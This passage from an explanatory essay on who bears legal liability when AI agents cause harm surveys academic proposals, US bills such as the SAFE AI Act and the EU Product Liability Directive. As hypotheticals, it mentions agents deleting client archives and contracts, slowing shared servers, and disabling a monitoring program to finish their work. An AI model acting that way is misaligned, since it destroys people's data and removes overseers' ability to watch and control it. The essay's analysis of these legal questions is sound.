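Under Shrestha's approach, the rules a court applies would depend on whether the harm came from human design or the system's own judgment. Ordinary product liability and negligence would cover harm from the manufacturer's design or a user's modifications. If the harm came from the system's judgment, the court would consider whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on the system's decision. It could then hold either, both or neither liable.

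One of Shrestha's examples is a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two chatbots developed their own shorthand for bargaining. This was surprising because nobody had programmed it, but developers program very little of what a modern language model does. Shrestha's distinction would put the backups, the slow database and the contracts folder in the same group, so liability would depend almost entirely on how much influence the developer and the user each had on the system. Weighing their influence is a sensible way to divide liability between them. Holding neither liable is harder to defend, since the victim had no influence on the system.

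Rachum-Twaig separates unforeseeable AI behaviour from the kinds that existing law can handle, but then bases liability on what people did about the risk. Designers and operators would have duties such as monitoring their systems, building in emergency brakes, and continuing to provide support and software patches. They would be liable if they failed to meet these duties; otherwise, a victim would have to prove negligence in the usual way. A court could check most of this without working out what the system was trying to do. The difficulty is choosing duties that help, since an emergency brake would not stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

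In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the resulting harm however careful they were, and ordinary compensation would not depend on whether the harm served the system's goal.

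Weil also wants punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, when a small incident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. The source of the harm could matter again here, because an agent that disables a monitoring program to finish its work reveals more about the risk of disaster than one that slows down a database. Courts would have trouble establishing the difference, but their mistakes would affect only the punitive damages.

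The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would add strict liability to negligence and product liability as grounds for suing frontier developers. The bill would also cancel contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses. Another of the institute's model bills (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model, and would allow joint and several liability along the supply chain.

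### Current law and pending bills

The United States has no general federal rule about who pays when an AI agent does harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But few precedents deal with rogue agents, and whether developers or users are responsible is unsettled. California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to disclose safety practices and report serious incidents, but according to California Senate District 11 it creates no new liability for harm.

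The SAFE AI Act would change this for some victims. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. "Unintended" presumably means not intended by the people involved. If an agent wiped a client's archive, it would not matter whether it did so to free space or for no apparent reason, as long as nobody had wanted it to. Evidence of what people wanted is also easier to find than evidence of why the agent acted, since much of it is in their instructions.

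Some cases would still be difficult. Slowing down a server that other companies use harms them, but is less obviously an action "against" them. If a firm's agent destroys the firm's own contracts, the firm may not be a third party.

The act is not yet law. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and on 4 December Hashim and colleagues described the bill as a discussion draft. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum standard, so states could adopt stronger protections.

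Other American proposals choose different conditions for liability:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing developers. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a company that deploys a system may have to stand in for a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach, and can then try to recover the developer's share.
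- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both developers and operators liable, under criminal as well as civil law.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
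- The draft Trump America AI Act would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

The last of these comes closest to the argument from foreseeability, but it tests the foreseeability of the harm directly, so a court would not first have to decide whether the harm came from goal pursuit, a side effect of normal operation, or abnormal behaviour.

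The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even a careful manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A developer therefore could not escape liability just by showing that its model had acted abnormally. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

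The directive also requires courts to presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

Only individuals can claim, however, and the directive does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, that person could sue the agent's developer under these rules, but the firm that lost its backups and contracts could not.
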